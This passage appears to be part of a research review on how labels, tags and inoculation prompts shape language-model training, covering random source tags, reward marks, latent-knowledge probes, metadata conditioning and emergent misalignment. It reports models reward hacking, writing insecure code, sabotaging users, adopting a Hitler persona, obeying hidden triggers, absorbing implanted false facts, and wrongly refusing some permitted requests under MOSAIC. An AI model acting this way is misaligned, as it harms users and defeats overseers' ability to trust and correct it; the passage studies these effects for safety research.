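MANCELLE and Pythia also differ in their pretraining text and their architecture, so the table can't show that the separate input caused the difference in results. Castillo and colleagues therefore trained a smaller MANCELLE with 412 million parameters and an ordinary model with 399 million, both on the same data and with the same training recipe.

The small MANCELLE scored 1.51 for concepts. The ordinary model scored 0.76 with a prompt and 0.93 with a small add-on fine-tuned separately for each concept. Adding a concept's direction to the ordinary model's internal activity raised its score to 1.43, but the replies were then gibberish. After the attacks, MANCELLE still scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

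However, the ordinary model started with a lower steering score and lost about as small a share of it as MANCELLE did. The matched study is good evidence that labels in pretraining give stronger control, but weaker evidence that they make the control harder to remove.

The study also does not show which part of the design produces the benefit. Neither ordinary model received the 844 units as plain tokens during pretraining, as the earlier models did with good and bad tokens, so the benefit could come from the separate encoder or from having rich labels early.

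The small MANCELLE gained control but lost general ability. It answered 20.8% of multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the ordinary model answered 30.0%. On a set of programming problems, it scored 1.2% and the ordinary model scored 10.4%. An even smaller model, with the same decoder but no encoder, also did better than MANCELLE on both. At 3 billion parameters, the gap to Pythia was narrow, and Castillo and colleagues attribute it to repeating their training text nearly ten times. Repetition can't explain the gap between the small models, which trained on the same documents for the same number of steps.

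### Who sets the control

The 844 units represent what a passage is about, not whether it is true or decent. When asked why Kobe beef is so expensive, with the control set to mortgages, MANCELLE compared the price to the balance on a high-interest loan and added that the beef typically comes from Argentina, when it actually comes from Japan. The control didn't prevent this mistake, though it didn't cause it either, since a reply with almost no steering made a similar one. The judge wouldn't have penalised the mistake, because it rated whether replies were on topic, not whether they were correct.

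Castillo and colleagues wanted a structure that a developer could use without committing to particular values in advance, and they don't present the units as values. The structure would therefore hold any setting equally firmly. If some combination of units stood for flattery, a developer could turn flattery up as reliably as down. Users who then asked for a straight answer would be trying to override the setting, like the attackers above.

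Even a well-meaning developer can set the control wrongly. MANCELLE accepts a one-sentence description of a concept, and a small network converts the description into units. When Castillo and colleagues described what they wanted to avoid, the model moved towards it, because the network encoded the subject of the sentence but not the negation. Reversing the units for the unwanted concept worked much better.

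Other developers openly treat the choice of rules as a setting. In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a few control tokens for each of five subjects, including alcohol and betting, and left the language model unchanged. An operator can add the alcohol tokens for a child's account and leave them out for an adult's. With five tokens per subject, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.8% of requests on a blocked subject and wrongly refused 4.3% of requests on other subjects. Mainstream models normally answer all the requests that were blocked. The operator, by choosing the tokens, decides whether a sixteen-year-old who asks how to help a drunk friend should get an answer.

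## Random tags: can a model learn what an arbitrary label means?

A language model learns what "good" means from ordinary text, before any labelled training. If it later writes well after a "good" label, the cause may be the labelled examples or just the meaning it had already learned. A random string has no prior meaning, so any effect it has on the model's writing must come from the labelled training.

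A familiar word can have a strong effect on its own. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on general instructions without labels. When they then gave it multiple-choice questions with "(Reward: 5)" beside a wrong option, it chose that option 59.7% of the time.

### Two sources with meaningless names

In *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used random tags to stand for two sources of information, one reliable and one unreliable. They extended the experiment in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024).

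They took 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias. Some of the training texts are definitions, which link an alias to a person and begin with one of two tags, each a random string of six characters. Other texts ask and answer a question about an alias, such as where the person lived or what they did. Here are two cases, with invented tags:

| Definition | Question in a separate text | Answer in that text |
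|---|---|---|
| kzvuqm xyz Cleopatra | What did xyz do? | Queen |
| tobxre abc Socrates | Where did abc live? | The UK |

Definitions with the first tag always agree with the answers, and definitions with the second never do. For example, a definition with the second tag might equate abc with Socrates, while an answer places abc in the UK, where Socrates never lived. The model, Pythia-2.8B, could learn which tag was reliable only by connecting definitions with answers in other texts.

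In the second stage of training, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, such as "kzvuqm bgn Darwin" and "tobxre qwe Curie", and no questions. The experimenters then asked what bgn and qwe did. A model that had learned both definitions would answer "scientist" twice, but if it had ignored one, it would have to guess and might say "king" because the data contain so many royals. Both definitions agree with the test answers this time, so the model's only reason to treat them differently is how reliable each tag was in the first stage. Treating them differently doesn't lower the training loss either, since the second stage has no questions to answer.

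### What the model absorbed

The model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions carried the reliable tag. Ordinary fine-tuning had changed how the model learned from later text, an effect Krasheninnikov and colleagues call implicit meta-learning. The training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had memorised "tobxre qwe Curie" about as well as "kzvuqm bgn Darwin", but it made less use of the first.

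Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences in accuracy as "small but significant", and plot the accuracies without giving exact figures. They repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people, and the averages have narrow confidence intervals. The differences were larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although overall accuracy was lower on those questions.

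Even in the first stage, the model didn't fully separate the two sources. Unreliable definitions made its answers slightly worse than no definition did, so it had partly absorbed statements that the rest of its training data contradicted.

The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable in the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. General knowledge may explain this, since facts such as where Socrates lived can help a model detect a wrong definition, but it isn't essential to the effect. A much smaller network, trained from scratch on a puzzle about lists of numbers, showed a weak effect, and a network that classifies images showed a strong one when trained on enough definitions.

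The effect also depended on word order. On the direct questions about names, it appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. Language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and the same problem seems to occur when a definition puts Cleopatra before xyz.

### When the tag and the evidence disagree

In the experiments so far, one tag always marked correct definitions and the other always marked incorrect ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how reliably the tags indicated whether a definition was correct. When the tags carried no information, the model ignored them and absorbed definitions according to whether the answers supported them. The more reliable the tags were, the more they affected how much the model absorbed the definitions they marked.

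In this test of labeller error, the model gave more weight to the tag than to the evidence when the tag was 95% reliable. For example, the usually reliable tag might introduce a false definition that links an alias to Cleopatra, while the training answers describe someone else. The usually unreliable tag might introduce a correct definition that links another alias to Darwin, with training answers that agree. When asked who the aliases were, the model gave the defined name more often in cases like the first than in cases like the second.

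The 2024 version added a third tag, which the model had never seen before the second stage. On the direct questions about names, the model learned new definitions best with this unknown tag, next best with the reliable tag and worst with the unreliable one. If the first stage had taught the model to give extra weight to the reliable tag, the model should have learned better with that tag than with the unknown one. The first stage may therefore have taught the model to discount the unreliable tag more than to favour the reliable one.

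That still doesn't explain why the reliable tag did worse than a new one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why. One possibility is interference, since by the second stage each old tag was already associated with a thousand other names. When they trained on both stages' data together, the reliable tag did better than the new one.

### How training could produce the effect

One proposed mechanism is gradient alignment. The gradient of a text is the direction in which training on it changes the model's parameters. If a definition and a question about the same alias have similar gradients, learning the definition also improves the answer. The first stage could make these gradients more similar for reliable definitions, where this helps, than for unreliable ones. Training on a new definition with the reliable tag would then change the model's answers even without an accompanying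 question.

Measurements partly support this. After the first stage, before the model had trained on any second-stage definitions, the gradients of those definitions were closer in direction to the gradients of the matching questions when the definitions carried the reliable tag. Theory also predicts less alignment when each training step averages over more texts, and the effect shrank with larger batches and nearly disappeared when each step used almost all the data. But general accuracy also fell, so the batch experiment is inconclusive.

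The second mechanism is selective retrieval, in which the model stores both kinds of definition but has learned to look up only the reliable kind. If it checked the tag while answering, its internal activations should contain some trace of which tag an alias had. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations, to find this trace, but the probe failed with the standard word order, where the effect was present. In a summary of the paper, Krasheninnikov concludes that the retrieval hypothesis is wrong or at least incomplete.

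Learning that one tag means "is" and the other "isn't" would not fully explain the model's behavior, because understanding a label and learning from text in accordance with it are different abilities. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried the actual words "is" and "is not" as tags, using only the second stage, the model absorbed the "is" statements better when asked for names, but not when asked for facts such as the person's country. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) gives a reading related to the "is"/"isn't" one, in which the model infers how reliable each source is because that would explain the answers.

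*Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on documents full of invented facts, with clear notices in plain English that the contents were false. When asked, the models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy. Training on them still implanted the false beliefs, and the notices weakened only the most outlandish ones. So a familiar label doesn't necessarily control learning better than a random one whose meaning the model has had to work out.

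### A nonsense word beside the answer

A tag can have a far larger effect when it appears next to the question. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put each definition in the same text as its question, the model relied on definitions with the reliable tag and ignored those with the other tag.

Jia and Wu's main experiment shows how far such reliance can go. They fine-tuned three open models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Every training answer was correct, and a mark such as "(Florp: 5)" always stood beside the correct option, with "(Florp: 0)" beside the others. At test time they moved the high mark to a wrong option. The table shows how often each model chose it:

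| Word in the mark | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 97.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Temperature | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Florp | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| No marks in training (tested with "Reward") | 16.4% | 12.7% | 12.3% |

The nonsense word worked as well as "Reward" at getting the models to choose the marked option. With the marks removed, the same models averaged between 72% and 78% correct, so they could answer most of the questions but had still chosen the marked option. A test that only removed the labels would have made them look sound. Telling the models to ignore the marks made no real difference. Qwen still followed the false mark 97% of the time, and Gemma followed it every time.

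Removing the label did reveal a weakness in school mathematics. Models trained with a perfectly reliable label solved only 32% to 41% of the problems without it, compared with 81% to 87% for models trained with a label that was right half the time. The models trained with the reliable label had apparently learned to read it and so learned less about solving the problems.

The label's meaning again affected the results when Jia and Wu changed the word after training. A Qwen model trained with "Reward" followed words of similar meaning most often, "Florp" and "Temperature" less, and "Cost" least. When "Quality: High" marked a wrong option, the model chose that option 80% of the time, though its fine-tuning had included no quality labels. A model can therefore learn an arbitrary label from scratch, but what it learns about a meaningful label transfers to other words according to their ordinary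 meanings.

### Alice, Bob and the truth inside the model

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that gives a wrong answer because of a label still represents the right one. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. On addition problems, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum under "Bob" only if its first digit was one too high, which meant accepting 31 + 25 = 66 and rejecting the correct sum, 56. Fine-tuning eight base models separately on each of 12 sets of questions produced 96 "quirky" models.

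They then trained linear probes on the activations from Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either, which was also the problem with the reporters in the diamond vault. On Bob's prompts, the two differ, and the probes mostly tracked the truth, especially when they read the middle layers.

To score a probe, Mallen and colleagues used the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one (AUROC), and then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance it recovered:

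recovered share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the experimenters trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones, as people might have to do with questions they can't check. The best method then recovered 75% of the gap, which corresponds to a score of about 0.79, given an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87.

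Results varied widely around the average. The same method recovered 88% of the gap for multiplication but 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. It also had correct answers to learn from. Two methods for finding truth without any answers, which rely on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, recovered only 15% and 36% when trained on Alice's and Bob's prompts together.

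In these models, the name changed the answer far more than it changed what the network represented. But Mallen and colleagues deliberately kept their changes to the pretrained models' weights small, and half the task still required true answers. A model that had learned from Bob's labels throughout pretraining might represent less of the truth. Representing the truth also didn't make the model state it. Sam and colleagues found a similar separation between recognising harm and avoiding it.

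### Source labels in pretraining

Real web text already has a label, the address of the site it came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* introduces MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown), a method that puts this address in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining and leaves it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with MeCo averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for ordinary pretraining on the same text. Ordinary pretraining needed 50% more text to reach 56.7%.

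Replacing each address with a random string gave exactly the same average. The tags only had to show which documents belonged together to produce this result, without identifying a source such as an encyclopedia. This weakens the idea that addresses help because the model has already learned which sites are good, although it could still learn which groups are useful.

Another advantage of meaningful addresses is that a developer can choose one when using the model. Without examples to imitate, the model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with a trivia site's address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content, and 54.7% with no address. Even invented addresses helped, but a random string the model has never seen would be unlikely to.

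How finely a label divides the text also matters. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores sped up pretraining about as much as URLs did. A model trained with these scores needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary pretraining on 100 billion. Coarse labels made no noticeable difference, and combining scores with URLs gave no further speedup. A good-or-bad token is about as coarse as a label can be, so on this evidence it may steer a model without helping it learn faster.

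Training with labels can also make a model perform worse when the labels are missing. With addresses on every document and no final unlabelled phase, the 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged only 50.3%. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) used artificial languages to study why. Each grammar combined five choices between two sets of rules, giving 32 possible grammars. Labels in front of half the training sentences revealed some or all of the choices. The researchers then gave the model the beginning of an unlabelled sentence and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically.

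| Choices revealed by the labels | 5 tokens given | 10 tokens given | 25 tokens given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

Given only five tokens, the models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely, and probes of their activations identified the grammar no better than chance. The averaging rule suggests why, since a model doesn't need to practise inferring the source when a label provides it. Half the sentences had no label, so an exact learner would still learn to infer the source. These networks did not, although their average prediction loss was about the same as without labels.

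With longer prompts, the models had enough evidence to recover, and labels sometimes helped. But people often type short questions without saying what kind of source should answer. A model that relies too heavily on quality labels in training could be poor at judging quality for itself when it gets such questions.

### A reliable source need not be true

In the experiment with aliases, a source counts as reliable if its statements help predict other text in the same data. The experimenters made sure this other text was right about Cleopatra. If the answers had come from a community of conspiracy theorists, the same training would have favoured a tag on that community's pamphlets. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that consistent support from conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could poison a model in this way.

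Developers can even train a model to treat false claims as true when they appear in a special tag. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) generated about 10,000 false facts and, for each, documents written as though it were true. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the documents, with each document's fact in the tag in the prompt, and mixed in some true facts so that the model would not learn to associate the tag with falsehood. They wanted the model to treat any new claim in the tag as true, which could be useful for testing how models behave when they don't detect that they are being tested.

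On simple questions about facts absent from training, the share of answers that acted on the false fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. In one example, the model invented supporting authorities and dismissed the truth as outdated. A readout of its internal activations showed words such as "false" and "wrong" no more often than when it recalled true facts. Without the tag, the model could still distinguish real things from invented ones, so training had not destroyed that general ability.

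Learning that a label signals reliability is therefore very different from caring about truth. The model learns a rule about which statements to use, and that rule can be no more accurate than the label. A model that cared about truth would give the label less weight when its own knowledge contradicted it. In the clearest tests of this here, with a tag that was right 95% of the time and with a nonsense word beside a wrong answer, the models followed the label.

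One label can override another. When Jia and Wu put "(Correct answer)" beside the right option and the high reward mark beside a wrong one, Qwen followed the reward mark only 13.8% of the time. They note that this measures competition between tags, not a preference for truth. Sutradhar and Roger's model likewise gave up its false facts more readily when challenged than models trained directly on each fact. But the challenge was a user's claim that authoritative sources disagreed, and a model that yields to such a claim might abandon a true statement just as easily.

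## Inoculation prompts: what happens when the label is taken away

Jia and Wu's models relied on a mark so heavily that they followed it to wrong answers. Inoculation prompting tries to use this kind of reliance. Developers who have to train on bad examples add a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, hoping the model will link the behaviour to the prompt. They leave the prompt out when people use the model.

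### Emergent misalignment

Much of the research on this method concerns a problem that Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned chat models on examples in which a user asks for help with a Python program and the assistant supplies insecure code without warning the user. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

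The usual test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and a second language model judges the answers. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that, after the insecure-code training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the questions resembled the coding tasks.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code, and the models stayed well behaved. In the other, the assistant wrote the same insecure code as before, but the users asked for it, for example to teach a security class. These models didn't become broadly misaligned on the usual test either. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request gives the code an innocent explanation, so the model doesn't have to become the kind of assistant that sabotages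 its users.

Training on harmless examples can also cause some misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found this in *Inoculation Prompting* when they trained GPT-4.1 to express odd tastes in art and music, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos.

### Asking for the behaviour, then removing the request

Two teams turned this observation into a method and published it in the same month under the same main title. The other team was Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. The method has three steps:

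1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour in the data.
2. Put it in front of the training examples, leave the answers as they are, and fine-tune as usual.
3. Remove the instruction when the model is in use.

Tan and colleagues' simplest example uses maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers, with "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When tested without that instruction, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model, also tested without any instruction, answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

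An inoculation prompt does much the same job as a bad label. Compare two invented training examples:

> Quality: bad. The capital of Australia is Sydney.

> Give a wrong answer. What is the capital of Australia? Sydney.

Both openings make "Sydney" easier to predict. After conditional training, the developer supplies the good label, whereas after inoculation the developer supplies no label. Wichers and colleagues also point out that conditional training needs someone to sort the good outputs from the bad ones. Inoculation needs only a description of the fault, which the developer can attach to the whole dataset.

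Inoculation is an unusually direct form of the label-removal test because every fine-tuning example carries the prompt, so the data contain no example of how to behave without it. A model that always gives wrong answers and a model that gives them only on request would fit the data equally well. If the bad behaviour appears without the prompt, the model has learned to produce it even when the label is absent. If it doesn't appear, the model may have learned to produce it only with the label, or may not have learned it at all.

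### How well it works

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested the method on three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Only two had been pretrained on text chosen to encourage good behaviour. After fine-tuning without inoculation, the models gave misaligned answers between 6.6% and 7.3% of the time. With a strong inoculation prompt, the rate was between 0.2% and 0.3%.

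Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and the odd tastes in art, using one general prompt that called the assistant malicious. The prompt greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases. Without the prompt, the models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The prompt described malice in general, which may be why it reduced the broad misalignment but left the narrow behaviour in place.

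Wichers and colleagues tried to suppress the narrow behaviour itself. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on solutions that pass a coding problem's one visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, although every solution it trained on was a cheat. The researchers think the model still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions. The method also made a model less likely to agree with users' wrong maths answers, and made another model's replies to Reddit posts less abusive.

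Wichers and colleagues' experiment with restaurant reviews resembles the problem of the hurried labeller. In the training data, reviews that mentioned a restaurant's ambience always had high ratings and other reviews had low ones. The test data reversed this pattern. During training, the prompt told the model that reviews about ambience have higher ratings. When the prompt was removed for testing, the model relied on ambience much less, and the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the misleading pattern. A developer who knows that a labeller prefers confident prose might be able to describe that preference in the same way, but Wichers and colleagues list the need for such knowledge as a limitation.

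The largest reported use of inoculation is at Anthropic. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company reported in 2025 that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in models that had learned reward hacking through reinforcement learning. Anthropic had also begun using inoculation to train its commercial model, Claude.

### Why a request can absorb a behaviour

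Tan and colleagues think that an inoculation prompt works by making the bad answer less surprising. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" 1% of the time when asked for the capital of Australia, and 50% of the time when asked for a wrong answer. The loss on "Sydney" is −log 0.01, or 4.6, without the request and −log 0.5, or 0.69, with it. Training raises the network's score for an answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. Here 1 − p is 0.99 without the request and 0.5 with it. The model then has less to learn, and it can learn the rest by responding more strongly to the request, without changing its usual answers.

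If this is right, prompts that already bring out the behaviour before training should work best. This was broadly true in four of Wichers and colleagues' five comparisons, where the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the behaviour and how well it worked was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the original Qwen2 model cheat, probably because it had not learned to follow instructions, yet inoculation still worked. The prompt therefore doesn't have to bring out the behaviour before training for inoculation to work.

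The prompt's meaning mattered in the two original papers. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a working prompt about code but didn't mention the errors, and it didn't prevent misalignment. They also trained a model to misbehave whenever a secret trigger appeared. A prompt that described misbehaviour in response to "an unusual token" mostly disabled the trigger without naming it, while prompts that didn't mention a trigger had much less effect.

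A model can also learn what a prompt means during training, as it did with the random tags in the previous section. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. The same approach worked less well with Alice, who writes in capitals.

A learned label can also cover related faults. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses invented words and moves inoculation to midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on risky advice, one model trained this way gave misaligned answers 21% of the time on questions like those in the fine-tuning data and 17% of the time on others, compared with 49% and 41% without the method. Models whose midtraining data concerned misuse or rogue behaviour also gained some protection against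 risky advice. Ordinary inoculation prompts did better on questions like those in the fine-tuning data and about equally well on others.

Small changes in wording can make an inoculation prompt much less effective. Wichers and colleagues found this when they changed "behave" to "respond" in an instruction to treat the user's solution as correct. They also saw signs that the protection weakens as training continues.

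### When the misalignment comes back

A model that rarely gives misaligned answers without the prompt may not have lost the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that they could bring it back fairly easily with other instructions, including one that told the model it writes secure code. Dubiński and colleagues studied this systematically and call it conditional misalignment, because the model misbehaves only when its input contains certain cues.

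Inoculation is the last of three remedies they examined. The first is to mix the bad data with good data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and all the other dishes were safe. In another, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The second is to train on the bad data first and on good conversations afterwards.

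The table compares misaligned answers to ordinary questions with those to questions that contained a cue. For the recipes, the cue was a mention of the sea or fishing, and for the code, it was an instruction about the format of the answer. The last row covers Betley and colleagues' control data, in which users asked for insecure code for teaching, and the cue was a mention of a class.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
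|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous recipes, 80% safe ones | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | about 0.04% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

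Even when only 5% of the mix was insecure code, the format cue brought out some misalignment. With the cue, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was 25.0% when insecure code made up 90% of the mix and, surprisingly, hardly lower when it made up 20%. But the good conversations kept most of the misalignment from showing on ordinary questions, where the rate stayed under 0.4% even in the 90% mix. Without good data, training on the same code had produced misaligned answers to a fifth of such questions.

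Further training on good conversations worked much better than mixing. The 0.41% rate with the cue is ten times the rate without it, but still small, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The teaching result also varied by model, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the same cue.

These are contrary-context tests, although most of the cues don't ask for anything bad. For example, a question about a fishing trip only resembles the poisonous recipes. The answers also go well beyond the training data. A cue from a coding task can bring out extreme views unrelated to code.

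### Cues with the opposite meaning

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the inoculation prompt that calls the assistant malicious. Restoring that prompt unsurprisingly brought misalignment back, but so did harmless system prompts, including instructions to be truthful or direct. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code behaved well under the same harmless prompts, so the inoculated training caused the effect.

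A second experiment mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a love of Wagner, into about 3,000 ordinary examples. The questions for those 90 answers all asked for an unusual answer format. A model trained on this data without inoculation called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with a prompt that asked for an unexpected character in role-play. When tested without the prompt, four of them never called themselves Hitler, and three did so at most 1% of the time.

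When the inoculation prompt was restored, nearly all the answers named Hitler, so inoculation had made the conditional behaviour stronger than the original problem. Prompts that forbade unexpected characters also brought the persona back, as did some that shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt. The results differed greatly between training runs. Under one harmless prompt about role-play, some models never named Hitler and others named him 90% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues left out one of the ten models because inoculation had failed on it altogether. They also tried an inoculation prompt about well-known people of the twentieth century, and only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

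The model apparently gave more weight to a prompt's form and vocabulary than to its meaning. If it had responded mainly to the meaning, forbidding the behaviour should have made it less likely.

### Training conditions that reduce the problem

Anthropic's results look much better than these, and Dubiński and colleagues tested two possible reasons. One is that in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own answers (on-policy training), while the models in the experiments above trained on text from other sources. To compare the two, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write obviously false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers with the same prompt.

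When the inoculation prompt was used again after training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own false answers and 21.6% if it had been trained on Qwen's. Training on its own answers removed the misalignment under two related prompts, one harmless and one that asked for correct answers. Training on their own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

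The second difference is that Anthropic's models write out their reasoning before they answer. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on Qwen's false answers, and misalignment under the restored prompt was 18.4%. When Qwen had reasoned before answering, misalignment was 3.1% with the reasoning included in the training text and 6.3% with it removed. The reasoning often explains that the user wants a wrong answer, so it may work like a longer inoculation prompt. Removing the reasoning left empty reasoning markers in the text, so the format may also have helped.

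They suggest a further reason, that reward hacking is less closely linked to evil in ordinary text than insecure code or a Nazi persona is. Their own results fit this order, but the experiments differ in many other ways. They didn't test reinforcement learning itself. They do report that MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried rewriting finished attempts to include permission to cheat, then fine-tuned on them, and still found misalignment, especially when the model worked as an agent. (Recontextualization, a related method, belongs to the next section.)

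### Any change of prompt can have some effect

Inoculation adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, which also makes them different from the prompts the model sees in use. This difference alone can suppress a behaviour in use, because a model may link whatever it learns to any fixed feature of the training prompts. Researchers call this conditionalization.

In 2026, researchers repeated seven set-ups from the two inoculation papers and added irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus or the name and job of an invented person. These prompts suppressed some of the learned behaviour in most set-ups. Even switching from one neutral prompt in training to another in testing lowered emergent misalignment. But irrelevant prompts made writing in Spanish and in capitals spread more widely, and the repeat of the coding experiment was inconclusive.

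Fixed inoculation prompts also often suppressed behaviour the developer wanted to keep. When the experimenters used thousands of rewordings of the prompt instead of a single fixed wording, the wanted behaviour usually recovered, but so did much of the unwanted behaviour. So part of inoculation's apparent benefit came from the change of prompt. The experimenters still concluded that inoculation, when it works well, mainly has a more selective effect.

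A prompt can also specify everything in the data, including what the developer wants the model to learn. In the Sydney example, a prompt that made "Sydney" certain would reduce the loss to zero, so training would teach the model nothing. A test without the prompt would show good behaviour only because the model had not changed.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* gives evidence that inoculation involves more than conditionalization. In its experiments, prompts that asked for bad behaviour reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did. Some of the protection also remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, which wouldn't happen if training had only tied the bad behaviour to the prompt.

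### Inside an inoculated model

A 2026 experiment compared a meaningful prompt with meaningless ones and measured the models' internal activity. The experimenter fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice, then tested them without a system prompt on 41 questions outside medicine. The version trained without a system prompt gave misaligned answers 37.4% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the version trained under the prompt that calls the assistant malicious and 14.3% for the version trained under unrelated facts. The original model's rate was 3.7%, so the meaningful prompt prevented the whole increase and the unrelated facts prevented about two-thirds of it.

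The experimenter then restored each training prompt and gave the same prompts to the original model. These are the rates on the usual eight questions:

| Prompt in training | Tested without it | Tested with it | Original model with the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the assistant malicious | 0.0% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| States an unrelated fact | 0.4% | 22.6% | 0.2% |

The malicious prompt raises misalignment from 0% to 36.8%, but the last column shows that it has the same effect on a model that never saw the bad advice, so the rise need not be hidden misalignment coming back. The unrelated fact, however, had become a new trigger. Five other factual statements, none of them in the training data, also produced misalignment 17% to 25% of the time, while an instruction about how to write did not. The model may therefore have learned to misbehave whenever the system prompt states a fact,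 as many ordinary system prompts do, although one instruction is weak evidence that instructions don't have the same effect.

The internal measurements suggest that both kinds of prompt hid much of what the model had learned. The experimenter took the average difference in activity between the misaligned model and the original one, and measured how far each inoculated model moved along that direction. With their training prompts restored, the models moved about halfway back towards the misaligned one, whether the prompt was meaningful or not. But a model trained on correct medical advice also lay 61% of the way from the original model to the misaligned one, so much of this direction must represent medical training in general.

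The evidence from medical questions is clearer. A judge scored how closely each answer matched the bad advice in the training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model trained without a prompt scored 0.77. The model inoculated with the malicious prompt scored 0.79 with that prompt and 0.05 without it, so it had fully learned the bad advice but rarely gave it unless prompted. Tan and colleagues' models kept their narrow behaviour without the prompt, so how much a behaviour depends on the label must vary with the details of training.

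In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) asked why some prompts bring the behaviour back and others don't. They inoculated two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice and tested them with many system prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to answer and compared it with the average activity on the inoculated training examples.

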